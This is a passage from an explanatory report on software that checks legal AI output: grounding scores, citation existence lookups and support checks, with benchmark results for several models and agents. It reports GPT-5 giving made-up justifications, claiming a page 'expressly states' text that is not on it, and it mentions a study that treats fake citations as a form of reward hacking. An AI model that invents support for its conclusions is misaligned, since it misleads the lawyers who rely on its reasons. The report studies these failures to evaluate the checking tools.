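|---|---|
| Numbers, such as liability caps | 67–74% |
| Obligations and entitlements | 65–74% |
| Facts, such as the governing law | 36–47% |
| Dates and deadlines | 29–35% |

The error rates look alarming partly because the standard was strict, and an answer counted as wrong if it dropped an exception or changed a modal verb. The judge labeled most of the rejected answers, 62 to 71%, as "scope" errors, a loose category for answers that capture the wrong aspect of a clause. A single language model made all of these judgments, and Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge that no expert validated its labels. The ranking of clause types is more convincing than the percentages because it was broadly the same for all four models. Yadav and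 Gurugubelli's explanation is that a date is usually one value to copy, while an obligation has a modal verb, triggers and exceptions, and a model can get any of them wrong.

They also measured whether models tend to drop conditions or invent them. Their Risk Direction Index is

RDI = (% of rejected answers with an extra condition − % with a missing condition) ÷ 100

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had nearly the same overall error rate, 52%, but GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions and Qwen3-32B tended to drop them. GPT-5.2 added a condition in 21.0% of its rejected answers and, given its RDI of +0.161, dropped one in about 4.9%. Qwen3-32B dropped a condition in 23.7% of its rejected answers and, given its RDI of −0.202, added one in about 3.5%.

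This difference matters for HalluGraph because an invented condition may add a new amount or relation that the tool can flag. But when a model drops the words "within 50 miles" from a non-compete clause, the remaining names and relations may all still match. If the formulas work as described, the tool should be more useful with a model like GPT-5.2 than with one like Qwen3-32B. A firm that compared the two models by overall error rate would have no reason to expect that.

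Yadav and Gurugubelli then tried to reduce the errors by having several copies of another model debate each extraction. On 120 contracts, invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but real clauses with wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. Detecting an invented clause was evidently much easier than correcting the content of a real one.

### What extraction does to a sentence

RP also depends on triples conveying the text correctly, which they don't always do. Abolhasani and colleagues manually checked 64 relations that GPT-5 had extracted from general articles. Half came from facts the judge could confirm from the graph and half from facts it couldn't. For each relation, they compared the two entities and the label with the passage the system had recorded as the source.

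In the successful half, the passage fully supported 88 of the 96 parts, or 92%. In the failed half, it supported 77, or 80%. The labels were the weakest part, with problems in nine of the 32 in the failed half. Two were invented, three were too general, and four were "distorted", meaning the extractor took content from the passage but changed its sense, for example by dropping a condition.

*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a detector that also works with triples, points out that if the extractor leaves out a modifier or a condition, the check evaluates a different proposition from the one in the answer. HalluGraph runs its extractor on both texts, so the loss can happen in both. Suppose the lease says "unless Westfield has failed to repair the roof" and the answer says "unless Westfield has repaired the roof". If the extractor drops both clauses, the remaining triples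 match perfectly.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), on an AI research assistant, reports a much more favorable audit, with problems in only 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples. The extractor distorted the direction or meaning of 0.27%, in one case by reversing cause and effect. Abolhasani and colleagues' higher error rate isn't surprising, because half of their sample came from known failures and they graded each part of a triple separately. Even at a 2.4% error rate, an answer with ten relations has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad triple if errors are independent.

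Neither audit used legal text, and HalluGraph's example extractor, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model. Abolhasani and colleagues found that the choice of model made a big difference. The share of facts that the judge could confirm fell from 91.4% to 75.1% when Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced GPT-5.

### What a pass leaves on record

Even if the extraction is perfect and the answer is correct and passes the check, a lawyer who wants to know which clause supports the answer's second sentence has only a score to consult.

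EG requires only that a matching entity exist somewhere in the documents or the question, and RP requires the same of a relation. Noël and colleagues don't describe any step that records which match the tool found. A 40-page lease might mention "Westfield" a hundred times. The lawyer can search for those mentions, as she could have done without the tool.

Each flag comes with an explanation that something is missing from the source. If Parkview isn't in the lease, the record can't cite a passage about it. Noël and colleagues call the result a "fine-grained audit trail", but a trail "from generated assertions back to source passages" is possible only for assertions that have a source passage. When the check works, it passes those assertions rather than flagging them.

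A check that records only flags leaves no record of the claims it passes, which are the ones a lawyer would go on to use. In Das and colleagues' GDPR test, 98.5% of the best system's claims had support, and a perfect check of this kind would have recorded none of them.

Noël and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that every flagged hallucination traces to specific entities or relations missing from the documents. This narrower claim holds up. A list of suspected errors with an explanation for each is useful, but a reader can't use it to trace a sound assertion back to the lease.

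### Would storing locations fix this?

HalluGraph could save its matches. It already has to find them to compute its scores, so recording their positions should take little extra work. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* describes a free software library that maps every extracted entity to its exact character positions in the source. TRACE-KG keeps the source passage and a supporting excerpt for each entity and relation. Enoki links each triple to words in the answer. If a mushroom grows in "China" according to the source but in "northern China" according to the answer, Enoki can mark only the word "northern" as unsupported.

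With this improvement, the record would show that "Parkview" matched the user's question but nothing in the lease. A reader of a correct answer could go straight to the rent clause. A reader checking the answer that omits the "unless" clause would see the exception there, if the tool saved the whole sentence and not just the words in the triple. The score would still be 1.0, so somebody would have to open the link to notice the omission.

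Recording only where each entity appears wouldn't be enough. The tool might find Harbor on the cover page, Westfield in the notices clause and $4,000 in a parking clause. All three locations would be correct, but they wouldn't support a statement about rent. The reader needs the location of the passage that states how the entities are related, and finding it depends on relation extraction, which is less reliable than entity extraction. Even that passage won't show an exception elsewhere in the lease, such as a clause 20 pages later that suspends the rent after a fire.

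Some assertions would have no recorded location. "The duty to pay is absolute" contains no name, date or amount, and the extractor may get no triple from it. The sentence is false, because Harbor doesn't have to pay if Westfield has failed to repair the roof. If the extractor gets no triple, adding the sentence to an otherwise faithful answer would leave the score at 1.0, and the record would have no entry for the sentence that the reader most needs to check.

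## Is it enough to confirm that the cited authority exists?

A false sentence such as "The duty to pay is absolute" looks more trustworthy with a case citation after it. The citation also gives software something it can check without relying on the retrieved documents. An existence check looks up the cited case or provision in a reference database, such as a collection of court opinions or a register of statutes.

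### From citation to database record

The software first has to find the citations in the text. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents a service that does this for American case law. Free Law Project is a non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Its parser, Eyecite, recognizes citations by their pattern of volume, reporter and page. In a sentence about *Obergefell v. Hodges*, for example, it picks out "576 U.S. 644" and records where the citation starts and ends.

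The software then normalizes the citation, or converts it to a standard form, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations are ambiguous. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, so the service tries all three. Statutes need their own rules. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (Ovcharov, 2026) used search patterns for Ukrainian court decisions that recognize 18 abbreviations for legal codes and expand "articles 3, 5, 7–9 and 12" into six separate references.

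Finally, the service searches CourtListener's roughly 18 million citations and returns a code:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Found | 576 U.S. 644 |
| 300 | More than one match | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | Valid form, but not found | 1 U.S. 200 |

Matching the volume and page numbers is not enough, because a model can attach the wrong name to a real citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The lookup returns the name of the case it found, and a person or another program has to compare that name with the one in the brief.

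The service doesn't look up statutes or journal articles. It also skips short forms such as *id.* and *supra*, which refer back to an earlier citation. A brief can therefore pass with many of its references unchecked.

### What a miss can mean

If a well-formed citation isn't in the database, the model may have invented it. But the legislature may have repealed the provision, the brief may use a form the software doesn't recognize, or the database may be incomplete.

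CiteCheck AI, a commercial tool from LawDroid, checks whether the cases cited in a brief exist. An OpenAI model extracts the citations from the uploaded brief. The tool then looks them up in CourtListener and compares the case names, which must be at least 80% similar to match. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), the lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi describes uploading the brief from *Mata v. Avianca*. In about 50 seconds, the tool flagged all the invented cases, some because the citation wasn't in the database and others because the name didn't match. It also caught the fakes Ambrogi had planted in one of his own briefs.

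However, it also flagged some of his real citations. Several cases had only a Westlaw number, in the form "2004 WL 123456", which the tool could not match in CourtListener, so it gave them the same message as the fake ones. It also rejected *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* because the database spells out "United States Department of Justice", and it scored the two names as only 71.7% similar.

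Ambrogi didn't mind, because he would rather check a few real cases than miss a fake one. That makes sense for a lawyer reviewing a brief before filing it. The same flags would be more harmful if opposing counsel treated them as proof of fabrication, or if a researcher counted them as hallucinations.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) more carefully records a legal citation that CourtListener can't match as "unverifiable" rather than fabricated. The only error a gap in the database can cause is to make a real citation look fake. The drawback of the cautious label is that it leaves many citations still to be checked. Of the 40,840 citations in that study, which included academic ones, 35% were unverifiable. AI checkers aren't always as cautious. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, the model Qwen3.5 flagged two-thirds of the correct citations that CourtListener lacked.

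The significance of a failed search therefore depends on how complete the database is. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly all court judgments since 2001, and one Canadian decision noted that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The United States has no free database with such complete coverage.

### The same answers against two databases

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how much the database matters. Four language models each answered the same 100 questions on Ukrainian law, and software extracted the statute citations from the 400 answers. It then looked for them in a graph that links court decisions to the provisions they cite. A provision counts as existing if at least one decision in the graph cites it. The score for an answer, called citation grounding (CG), is

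CG = citations found in the graph ÷ all citations in the answer

and a model's score is the average over its answers that contain a citation.

Ovcharov ran this check against two versions of the graph, built from the same national court register about ten weeks apart. The sparse version had about 467,000 citation records from some 33,000 decisions, and the dense one had 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The answers, the extraction software and the formula stayed the same.

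| Model | Score, sparse graph | Score, dense graph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 |

The dense graph contains almost all of the citations that seem invented when checked against the sparse graph. Across the four models, the sparse graph lacked 386 of 1,654 citations, and the dense graph lacked four. Against the sparse graph, the models seem to have invented 15 to 21% of their citations, which is roughly what the first version of Ovcharov's paper concluded. That conclusion looked credible because the range was close to the error rates that Magesh and colleagues had found for American tools.

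Ovcharov explains the difference with a simple sampling model. If a graph contains each citation record from the full collection with probability p, a provision with k records in that collection appears in the graph with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the sparse graph, p is about 0.0014. A provision that courts have cited 100 times has a 13% chance of appearing, while one with 3,000 citations has a 99% chance. Rarely cited provisions are therefore the most likely to be missing. Citation counts are very uneven, and in Ovcharov's earlier analysis of the register, 6,168 provisions accounted for 73% of all citations. When Ovcharov drew random samples about the size of the sparse graph from the dense one, the models' scores came within 0.018 of the originals on average.

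The sampling model explains the average score better than it explains the individual gaps. The sparse graph lacked six consecutive articles on customs offences, as well as several articles on war crimes that Ovcharov describes as among the most heavily litigated in the register. A random sample would rarely miss provisions with so many citations. The data collection probably hadn't yet reached certain courts or years, which the sampling model doesn't account for. Either way, the database was incomplete, and the AI models had cited real law.

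### Can existence scores rank models?

The ranking of the models also changes between the two graphs, but neither ranking is reliable. Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times to see whether the gap between any two models was larger than the choice of questions could explain. None of the six pairs had a gap that large, whatever the size of the graph.

The result is a little less certain for the sparse graph. A routine update had overwritten the original, so Ovcharov apparently ran the test on a simulated replacement. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.035 against the replacement and 0.064 against the original.

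But the published counts are another reason to distrust the sparse ranking. Haiku comes first when the score is an average over answers, because an answer with one citation counts as much as an answer with twelve. If we count individual citations instead, Haiku comes last, with 27% of its citations missing from the sparse graph, compared with 21 to 23% for the other three models.

The four models' scores against the dense graph differ by at most 0.010. Ovcharov acknowledges that a much larger set of questions might show that some of these differences are real. With 100 questions, a firm choosing between the models would learn almost nothing from the scores.

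### What the flags were worth

Ovcharov also checked the flagged citations against a separate register that contains the text of the legislation. All 54 distinct citations in one set of flags from the sparse graph were real. They came from a fifth system, LEX Chat, a RAG product from Ovcharov's own company, which he left out of the comparison because it searches the same court register that supplied the graph. For the other four models, the drop from 386 missing citations to four also suggests that most of the flagged citations were real.

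The dense graph's four flags were more useful:

| Flagged citation | What the register showed |
|---|---|
| Housing Code, Article 393 | Fabricated, since the code ends at Article 193 |
| Civil Code, Article 1522 | Fabricated, since the code ends at Article 1308 |
| Labour Code, Article 210 | Real and in force, but no decision in the graph cites it |
| Labour Code, Article 261 | Unresolved, but probably repealed |

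The last article's number is within the code's range, but the article appears in no edition in the register. Two neighbouring articles are also missing, which is consistent with a repeal, but the register's historical texts could also be incomplete.

Ovcharov describes existence checking against a dense graph as a "high-precision, low-recall" detector of fabricated article numbers. The evidence for high precision is thin, because precision is the share of flags that are correct, and only two of the four flagged citations were definitely fabricated. More impressively, the check wrongly flagged at most two of 1,108 distinct citations, and a lawyer could look into all four flags in a few minutes.

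Low recall is the bigger problem for statutes. The Ukrainian Civil Code has articles numbered up to 1308, so nearly any smaller number a model invents will match a real article. The check caught Article 1522, but it would probably have accepted an invented reference to Article 522. It also didn't extract citations to laws outside the main codes and the Constitution, so it could not have flagged invented citations to those laws.

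An American case citation is harder to fake because the name, volume, reporter and page all have to agree. A model that invents them will rarely produce a combination that matches a real case. This supports the claim in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) that "database lookup largely solves the fake citation problem", as long as the database is close to complete. The check also takes little effort. Free Law Project's service handles up to 250 citations in one request, and the lookup doesn't need a language model, so there is little excuse for filing a brief without running the check.

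For statutes, an official register is a better reference than a graph built from court decisions, since a provision can be in force for years before a court cites it. The graph check flagged Article 210 of the Labour Code, but the register confirmed that the article exists. If only a graph is available, Ovcharov recommends publishing its size and date with every score.

### Does removing fake citations improve the rest?

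Even if a firm deletes every citation that its software can't find, the answer may still misuse the real authorities that remain. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 72 Chinese legal research tasks, each requiring a long report with citations to statutes and cases.

Software judged every citation for existence, fidelity (whether the report describes the source accurately) and applicability (whether the source supports the claim for which the report cites it). Each judgment gives a score from 0 to 1, and a statute that exists but is no longer in force gets half credit for existence. The report's trust score is

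Trust = average of (existence × fidelity × applicability) over all its citations.

One report cited a real appellate judgment but failed on fidelity. It described the court as having treated a clause about land-use rights as a gift contract, but one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected it.

Another failed on applicability. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law for the claim that the ordinary right to revoke a gift doesn't apply to real estate given in a divorce agreement. That article allows donors to revoke a gift before transferring the property, with a few exceptions, none of which concerns divorce agreements. If anything, it supports the opposite conclusion. An existence check would have passed both citations.

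Li and colleagues then had a language model revise the reports from one system. That system used a Qwen model with tools for searching statutes and cases. The reviser received only the existence results in one version and all three judgments in another.

| Average score | Original reports | Existence feedback | All three judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.911 | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| Fidelity | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.971 |
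| Applicability | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| Trust | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.888 |

Existence feedback removed nearly all the citations that the software could not find, and trust rose as a result. Fidelity and applicability fell slightly, but much of the fall may come from the scoring rules rather than from the reviser making the remaining citations worse. If the software can't find a case, it has no text to compare with the report, so it skips the fidelity and applicability checks and counts both as 1. Deleting an invented case therefore removes two perfect scores from the averages.

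The separate figures for case citations show the size of this effect. The original reports cited 146 cases, of which the software could not find 29. After existence feedback there were 104, with two not found. If all the missing cases received automatic scores of 1, we can subtract them and calculate the averages for the cases that the software did find:

| Case citations | Original reports | Existence feedback |
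|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, all cases | 0.812 | 0.784 |
| Fidelity, found cases only | 0.765 | 0.779 |
| Applicability, all cases | 0.829 | 0.764 |
| Applicability, found cases only | 0.786 | 0.760 |

Among the cases that the software found, fidelity rose slightly and applicability fell slightly, so the reports used real cases about as well as before. This is expected, since a list of missing citations gives the reviser no reason to reread the others.

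With all three judgments, applicability for cases rose to 0.953, but the reports cited only 74 cases, about half the original number. Some of the improvement must have come from deleting badly used cases rather than describing them better. Deleting them can still be right, but it leaves the reader with less authority for the report's claims. Li and colleagues also used the same kind of automatic judgment to guide the revision and to grade it, so the higher score may partly reflect revisions tailored to that judgment.

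A legal expert audited a sample of the software's judgments and mostly agreed with them. The expert and the software agreed on whether a statute existed 99% of the time. For cases, they agreed on existence only 87% of the time, compared with 96% on whether the case supported the claim. Identifying a case from an incomplete name or docket number can evidently be difficult.

Better retrieval doesn't remove the need for these checks. When the Qwen system could search only statutes, its 72 reports cited two cases in total and had an average trust score of 0.795. With case search added, they cited 146 cases and the score fell to 0.743. Case search gave the reports far more evidence, but also more authorities to misdescribe. A system can avoid this risk by citing very little. The legal product Farui had the highest trust score, 0.913, but its reports covered less than half of what the tasks required.

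### What a lookup leaves on record

An existence check can leave a more useful record than a grounding score does. Free Law Project's service returns each citation as written, its position in the text, its standard form, the result of the lookup and details of any matching case. A reader can use this record to go straight from a citation in the answer to the opinion. LawDroid advertises "complete audit trails" as part of CiteCheck's final step. A saved lookup would provide part of such a trail, especially if it included the date and the database used.

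The record doesn't show whether the authority is still good law, because an overruled decision stays in the database. A lookup of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which has been overruled, would still succeed. Hicks recommends checking a citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions have overturned or weakened a case.

The link also leads to the whole opinion without identifying the relevant passage. A lookup of *Robers v. United States*, which Westlaw's tool misstated, would have returned code 200 and the correct name, but the reader would still have had to find page 642 to see the error.

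## Can software tell whether the cited passage supports the assertion?

To catch the error about *Robers*, software would have to open page 642 and compare the Court's holding with the sentence that cites it. This is a support check, a judgment of whether the cited passage backs the assertion. The fidelity and applicability judgments in LegalCiteTrust were checks of this kind. Such checks need the text of the authority as well as proof that it exists.

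### Why a shared topic is not enough

Suppose a brief argues that courts may review how states draw congressional districts. It quotes the Supreme Court as saying that nothing in the Constitution's Elections Clause would "immunize" those districts from judicial review, and it cites *Bartlett v. Strickland*. The quotation comes from *Wesberry v. Sanders* and doesn't appear in *Bartlett*. *Bartlett* is a real Supreme Court decision that also concerns drawing districts, but it interprets the Voting Rights Act.

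The example comes from *Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026), in which Apurv Verma of Bloomberg swapped the two cases to test a language model, which accepted the false citation. BERTScore would probably have the same trouble with this swap as with a swapped landlord, because both cases are about voting and districts.

The problem is worse within a single opinion. One page may state a rule, another may describe an argument the court rejects, and a third may belong to a dissent. All three can use the same legal terms about the same dispute.

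### Wrong cases and wrong pages

Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, kept those that directly supported a legal proposition, and altered them in three ways. Each model received the citing paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation had no pinpoint. Its task was to label the citation as "on point" or not and give a reason. The table shows the range across fourteen configurations: thirteen models, one of them tested at two reasoning settings.

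| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: a case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Caught: another case cited nearby | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Caught: right case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Valid citations flagged by mistake | 4–44% | 5–52% |

The summary figure of 93 to 100% for detecting wrong cases covers only substitutes unrelated to the original case. When the substitute came from the same discussion, some models missed a quarter of the errors. Wrong pages were even harder to detect. Models did much better at spotting altered claims on PARCEL, but there they could search the full opinion for support.

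Models that caught more wrong pages often rejected more valid citations too. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages, 60.6%, but flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of the valid citations but caught 36.5% of the wrong pages. GPT-5.4 offered a better compromise when it could reason at length before answering. It caught 59.8% of the wrong pages and flagged 13.1% of the valid citations. Without the extra reasoning, it caught 48.5% of the wrong pages.

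The labels behind these figures are imperfect. Three legal analysts reviewed a small sample and agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the substituted pages may therefore support the proposition, in which case the models were right to accept them. The figures for wrong pages in briefs come from at most 145 citations, because the others had no pinpoint to alter.

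Some of the false alarms may also be correct, since the test assumes that every original citation was sound. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a review of medical journals that put the share of citations misstating their source at 25.4%, with serious errors in 11.9%. Judges and appellate lawyers may be more careful, but they probably make some errors too.

### Reasons that the model made up

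A model's explanation could be useful in an audit trail if it identified the words on the page that support the assertion. But when Verma examined the wrong pages that GPT-5 had accepted, about two-thirds of its explanations included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there.

In one example, a court had quoted a rule that "statements must be analyzed in context" from page 364 of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a sentence about judging misrepresentations in context, which it wrongly attributed to that page.

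In another example, involving *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, GPT-5's explanation attributed the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement" to the page the model had received. The phrase is in the opinion, but on a different page. It probably came from GPT-5's training data or from the paragraph the model was checking. A lawyer who recognized the phrase might well trust the explanation and not look at the page.

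A simple text search would have caught many of these mistakes. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citing passage that contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. In the other 8%, the words did appear on the substituted page, so GPT-5 may have been right. Brackets and ellipses can cause a text search to miss a real match, but a person can resolve a failed match quickly. It makes sense to run this search before using a model.

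### What stricter instructions cost

Verma next told the models to look for any quoted words on the page and to judge that page rather than the case as a whole. Verma also told them not to say that a page "expressly states" something unless the words or a close paraphrase appeared there.

Recall on wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points for opinions and 7 to 36 for briefs. False positive rates rose too, by 1 to 25 points. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, recall on opinions rose from 59.8% to 73.2% and the false positive rate from 13.1% to 19.5%.

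Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more skeptical overall, not more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its false positive rate on opinions rose more than its recall. It is less convincing for Opus 4.6, whose recall on briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3% while its false positive rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. Whether the instructions are worth using can evidently depend on the model.

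### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, two of which give the wrong page. If GPT-5.4 with reasoning checks them at the rates measured on court opinions, the expected results are:

errors caught = 2 × 0.598 ≈ 1.2

errors missed = 2 × 0.402 ≈ 0.8

false alarms = 38 × 0.131 ≈ 5.0

The calculation assumes that the other 38 citations are sound, that all 40 cite cases as direct support for a proposition, and that the software has the right text for each one. It also assumes that the two errors are about as hard to spot as the ones Verma planted. The results are averages, so the software could do better or worse on any particular brief.

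The lawyer would get about six flags, and roughly one in five would point to a real error. Of the 34 citations without a flag, about 2.4% would be wrong, compared with 5% before the check. If the model's chances of catching the two errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.598²). The flags are a sensible guide to which pages to open first, but a citation without a flag could still be wrong.

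Other settings shift the balance between missed errors and wasted checks. All rows in this table use the rates for court opinions.

| Model and instructions | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, standard | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

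For GPT-5.4, the strict instructions produce about nine extra false alarms for each extra error caught. That may be worth it in a Supreme Court brief but not in a routine motion.

The results for briefs are more hopeful. GPT-5.4 with reasoning and the standard instructions caught 82.0% of wrong pages in briefs and flagged 14.4% of valid citations. At those rates it would catch 1.6 errors, miss 0.4 and raise 5.5 false alarms. Verma suggests that briefs may state narrower propositions than opinions do, which would make a wrong page easier to spot, but did not test this.

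### When the software has to find the page

Verma gave the models the relevant text, but a working tool has to find it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026) tests this larger task with LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and Princeton researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 each pair a real case with a language model's statement of its holding, and 258 of those statements are wrong.

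The researchers tested agents, which are language models that choose their own next step. The GPT-5 agent could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations in CourtListener, search inside opinions and search the web. It kept a list and marked each item as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar access.

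The GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code found fewer errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Their recall varied widely by type of error:

| Type of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
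| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The scores for misrepresented content call for some caution because about three in five of those errors in the full benchmark are the model-written holdings from an earlier 2024 study. An agent that does well on them has shown that it can recognize a wrong summary of a case, but a brief more often contains a subtler error, such as a rule stated a little too broadly.

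### Missing pages and missing cases

Scores for wrong pages are also low because free copies of opinions sometimes lack the reporter's page numbers. In one excerpt, a brief cited pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* for two quotations. The GPT-5 agent found both in CourtListener's copy, but that copy had no page markers, so the agent correctly left the page as pending and did not flag it.

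This was sensible, but the agent's final answer lists only suspected errors, so a page it couldn't check looks the same as one it confirmed. A useful record would keep the "pending" label, so the lawyer knows to look up the page elsewhere.

It is unclear how much of the problem is due to missing page numbers. In May, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that GPT-5's recall on wrong pages was only 18.2%, which they attributed to lack of access rather than the model's ability. The current paper reports 52.8%, plus or minus 16 points. Some of the increase may come from flagging more in general, since the agent's overall precision was 47.6% in the earlier version, which the team posted on its project site, *Legal Hallucination*.

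The current paper also reports that 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. This can't explain why GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong pages and Claude Code missed almost all of them, unless the wrong pages were concentrated in those opinions. Verma's models missed many wrong pages even when given the correct text, so better databases would help but probably wouldn't be enough.

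The two agents also handled gaps in the database differently. Of the 132 correct citations in the test portion that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find, the GPT-5 agent flagged 25% as errors and Claude Code about 11%. When the citation number returned nothing, Claude Code often searched for the case by its content. This avoids many false alarms but doesn't confirm that the citation number is right.

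Length is another obstacle. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations, while the excerpts had a median of two. Even on the excerpts, GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps, and it reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them, sometimes after repeating a lookup that had already failed. Running out of steps accounted for more than a third of the missed errors that the researchers analyzed.

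Still, the agent found more than ten real mistakes in briefs that lawyers wrote before language models were in common use. One brief cited volume 216 of a reporter instead of 276, and another cited page 67 of *Benson* instead of page 68. A tool that finds errors like these is worth having, even if someone has to sort through its false alarms.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Both legal tests predate the current generation of models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and nobody seems to have published results for these two models on the same legal citations. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) dates Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model in Verma's test, to February 2026 and Opus 4.8 to May.

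The closest evidence concerns citations in scientific papers. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published VeriCite, a set of 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning. Each comes with a passage from the cited paper, and the model must label the citation as correct or as one of nine types of error. When scored only on whether they called each citation correct or incorrect, GPT-6.1-sol reached an average F1 of 93.2% over the two classes and Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8%.

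These scores are encouraging, but they don't show that the newer models would catch a wrong page in a court opinion. In 431 of the 949 incorrect citations, the passage doesn't support the claim at all, and this type was the easiest for models to identify. Many of those passages probably concern a different subject, so they would be more like Verma's unrelated cases than his wrong pages.

Models were much worse at naming subtler errors. F1 across the eight models ranged from 28% to 53% for overgeneralization, such as applying a source's finding about Twitter to all social media. For claims that the passage supported only in part, it ranged from 19% to 43%. A model can detect an error and still label it incorrectly, so these figures measure diagnosis more than detection. But a lawyer who receives a mislabeled flag may look for the wrong problem.

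In their written reasoning, the models also sometimes corrected a wrong name or phrase before judging the citation, and so missed the error. A checker for legal briefs would make the same mistake if it read "landlord" where the brief says "tenant."

*RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, offers a little more evidence of progress. On 100 test claims, a GPT-5.6 model was more accurate than smaller models at judging whether a source supported a claim, at every reasoning setting. However, the tool matched claims to their references with 86% accuracy, and when it picks the wrong reference, even a perfect support check will examine the wrong source.

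### Can a firm rely on a checker's published score?

Running a large language model on every sentence is expensive, so developers often use cheaper scoring programs. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether a scorer that works well on one data set also works on another. They ran eight scorers on four sets of generated answers in which people had judged whether the evidence supported each sentence. The table gives the AUC for three of the scorers. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

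| Data set | BERTScore | Inference model (NLI) | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The inference model was the best of the eight on short claims but close to guessing on LFQA. The same model came first on another set of long answers with much shorter evidence, so answer length alone doesn't explain its poor result on LFQA. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents, was the most consistent, though it rarely came first. None of the eight worked well on ExpertQA.

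Ding and colleagues then picked the scorer with the best average on three data sets and applied it to the fourth. On average, its AUC was 0.172 below that of the best scorer for that set. When they used MiniCheck on every set, the gap was only 0.044.

Opus 4.8 was also used as a judge. Its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, with no collapse on LFQA, but the model cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and could give different answers on different runs. It also failed to return a usable score for 15% of the items.

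Two language models can make the same mistakes about what counts as support, so a second model is not an independent check on the first. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 items, their agreement with each other was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47.

None of these data sets covers law, but the legal results fit the pattern. BERTScore reached 0.91 on LFQA but only 0.60 on Noël and colleagues' lease questions. A law firm therefore needs to test a checker on a sample of its own documents, with lawyers judging whether each passage supports the assertion.

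Vendors already sell tools that promise some check of whether a citation supports the text. In *Fighting Hallucinations*, the lawyer and columnist Nicole Black writes that BriefCatch RealityCheck can identify inaccurate holdings and subtle mischaracterizations, and that Benchly's Beyond Assure scores whether a case fits the text that cites it. She advises lawyers to look into accuracy metrics but gives none for either tool. A buyer should ask for recall and false positive rates on wrong pages, since a good overall score may come mostly from catching fake cases.

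### What the check could leave on record

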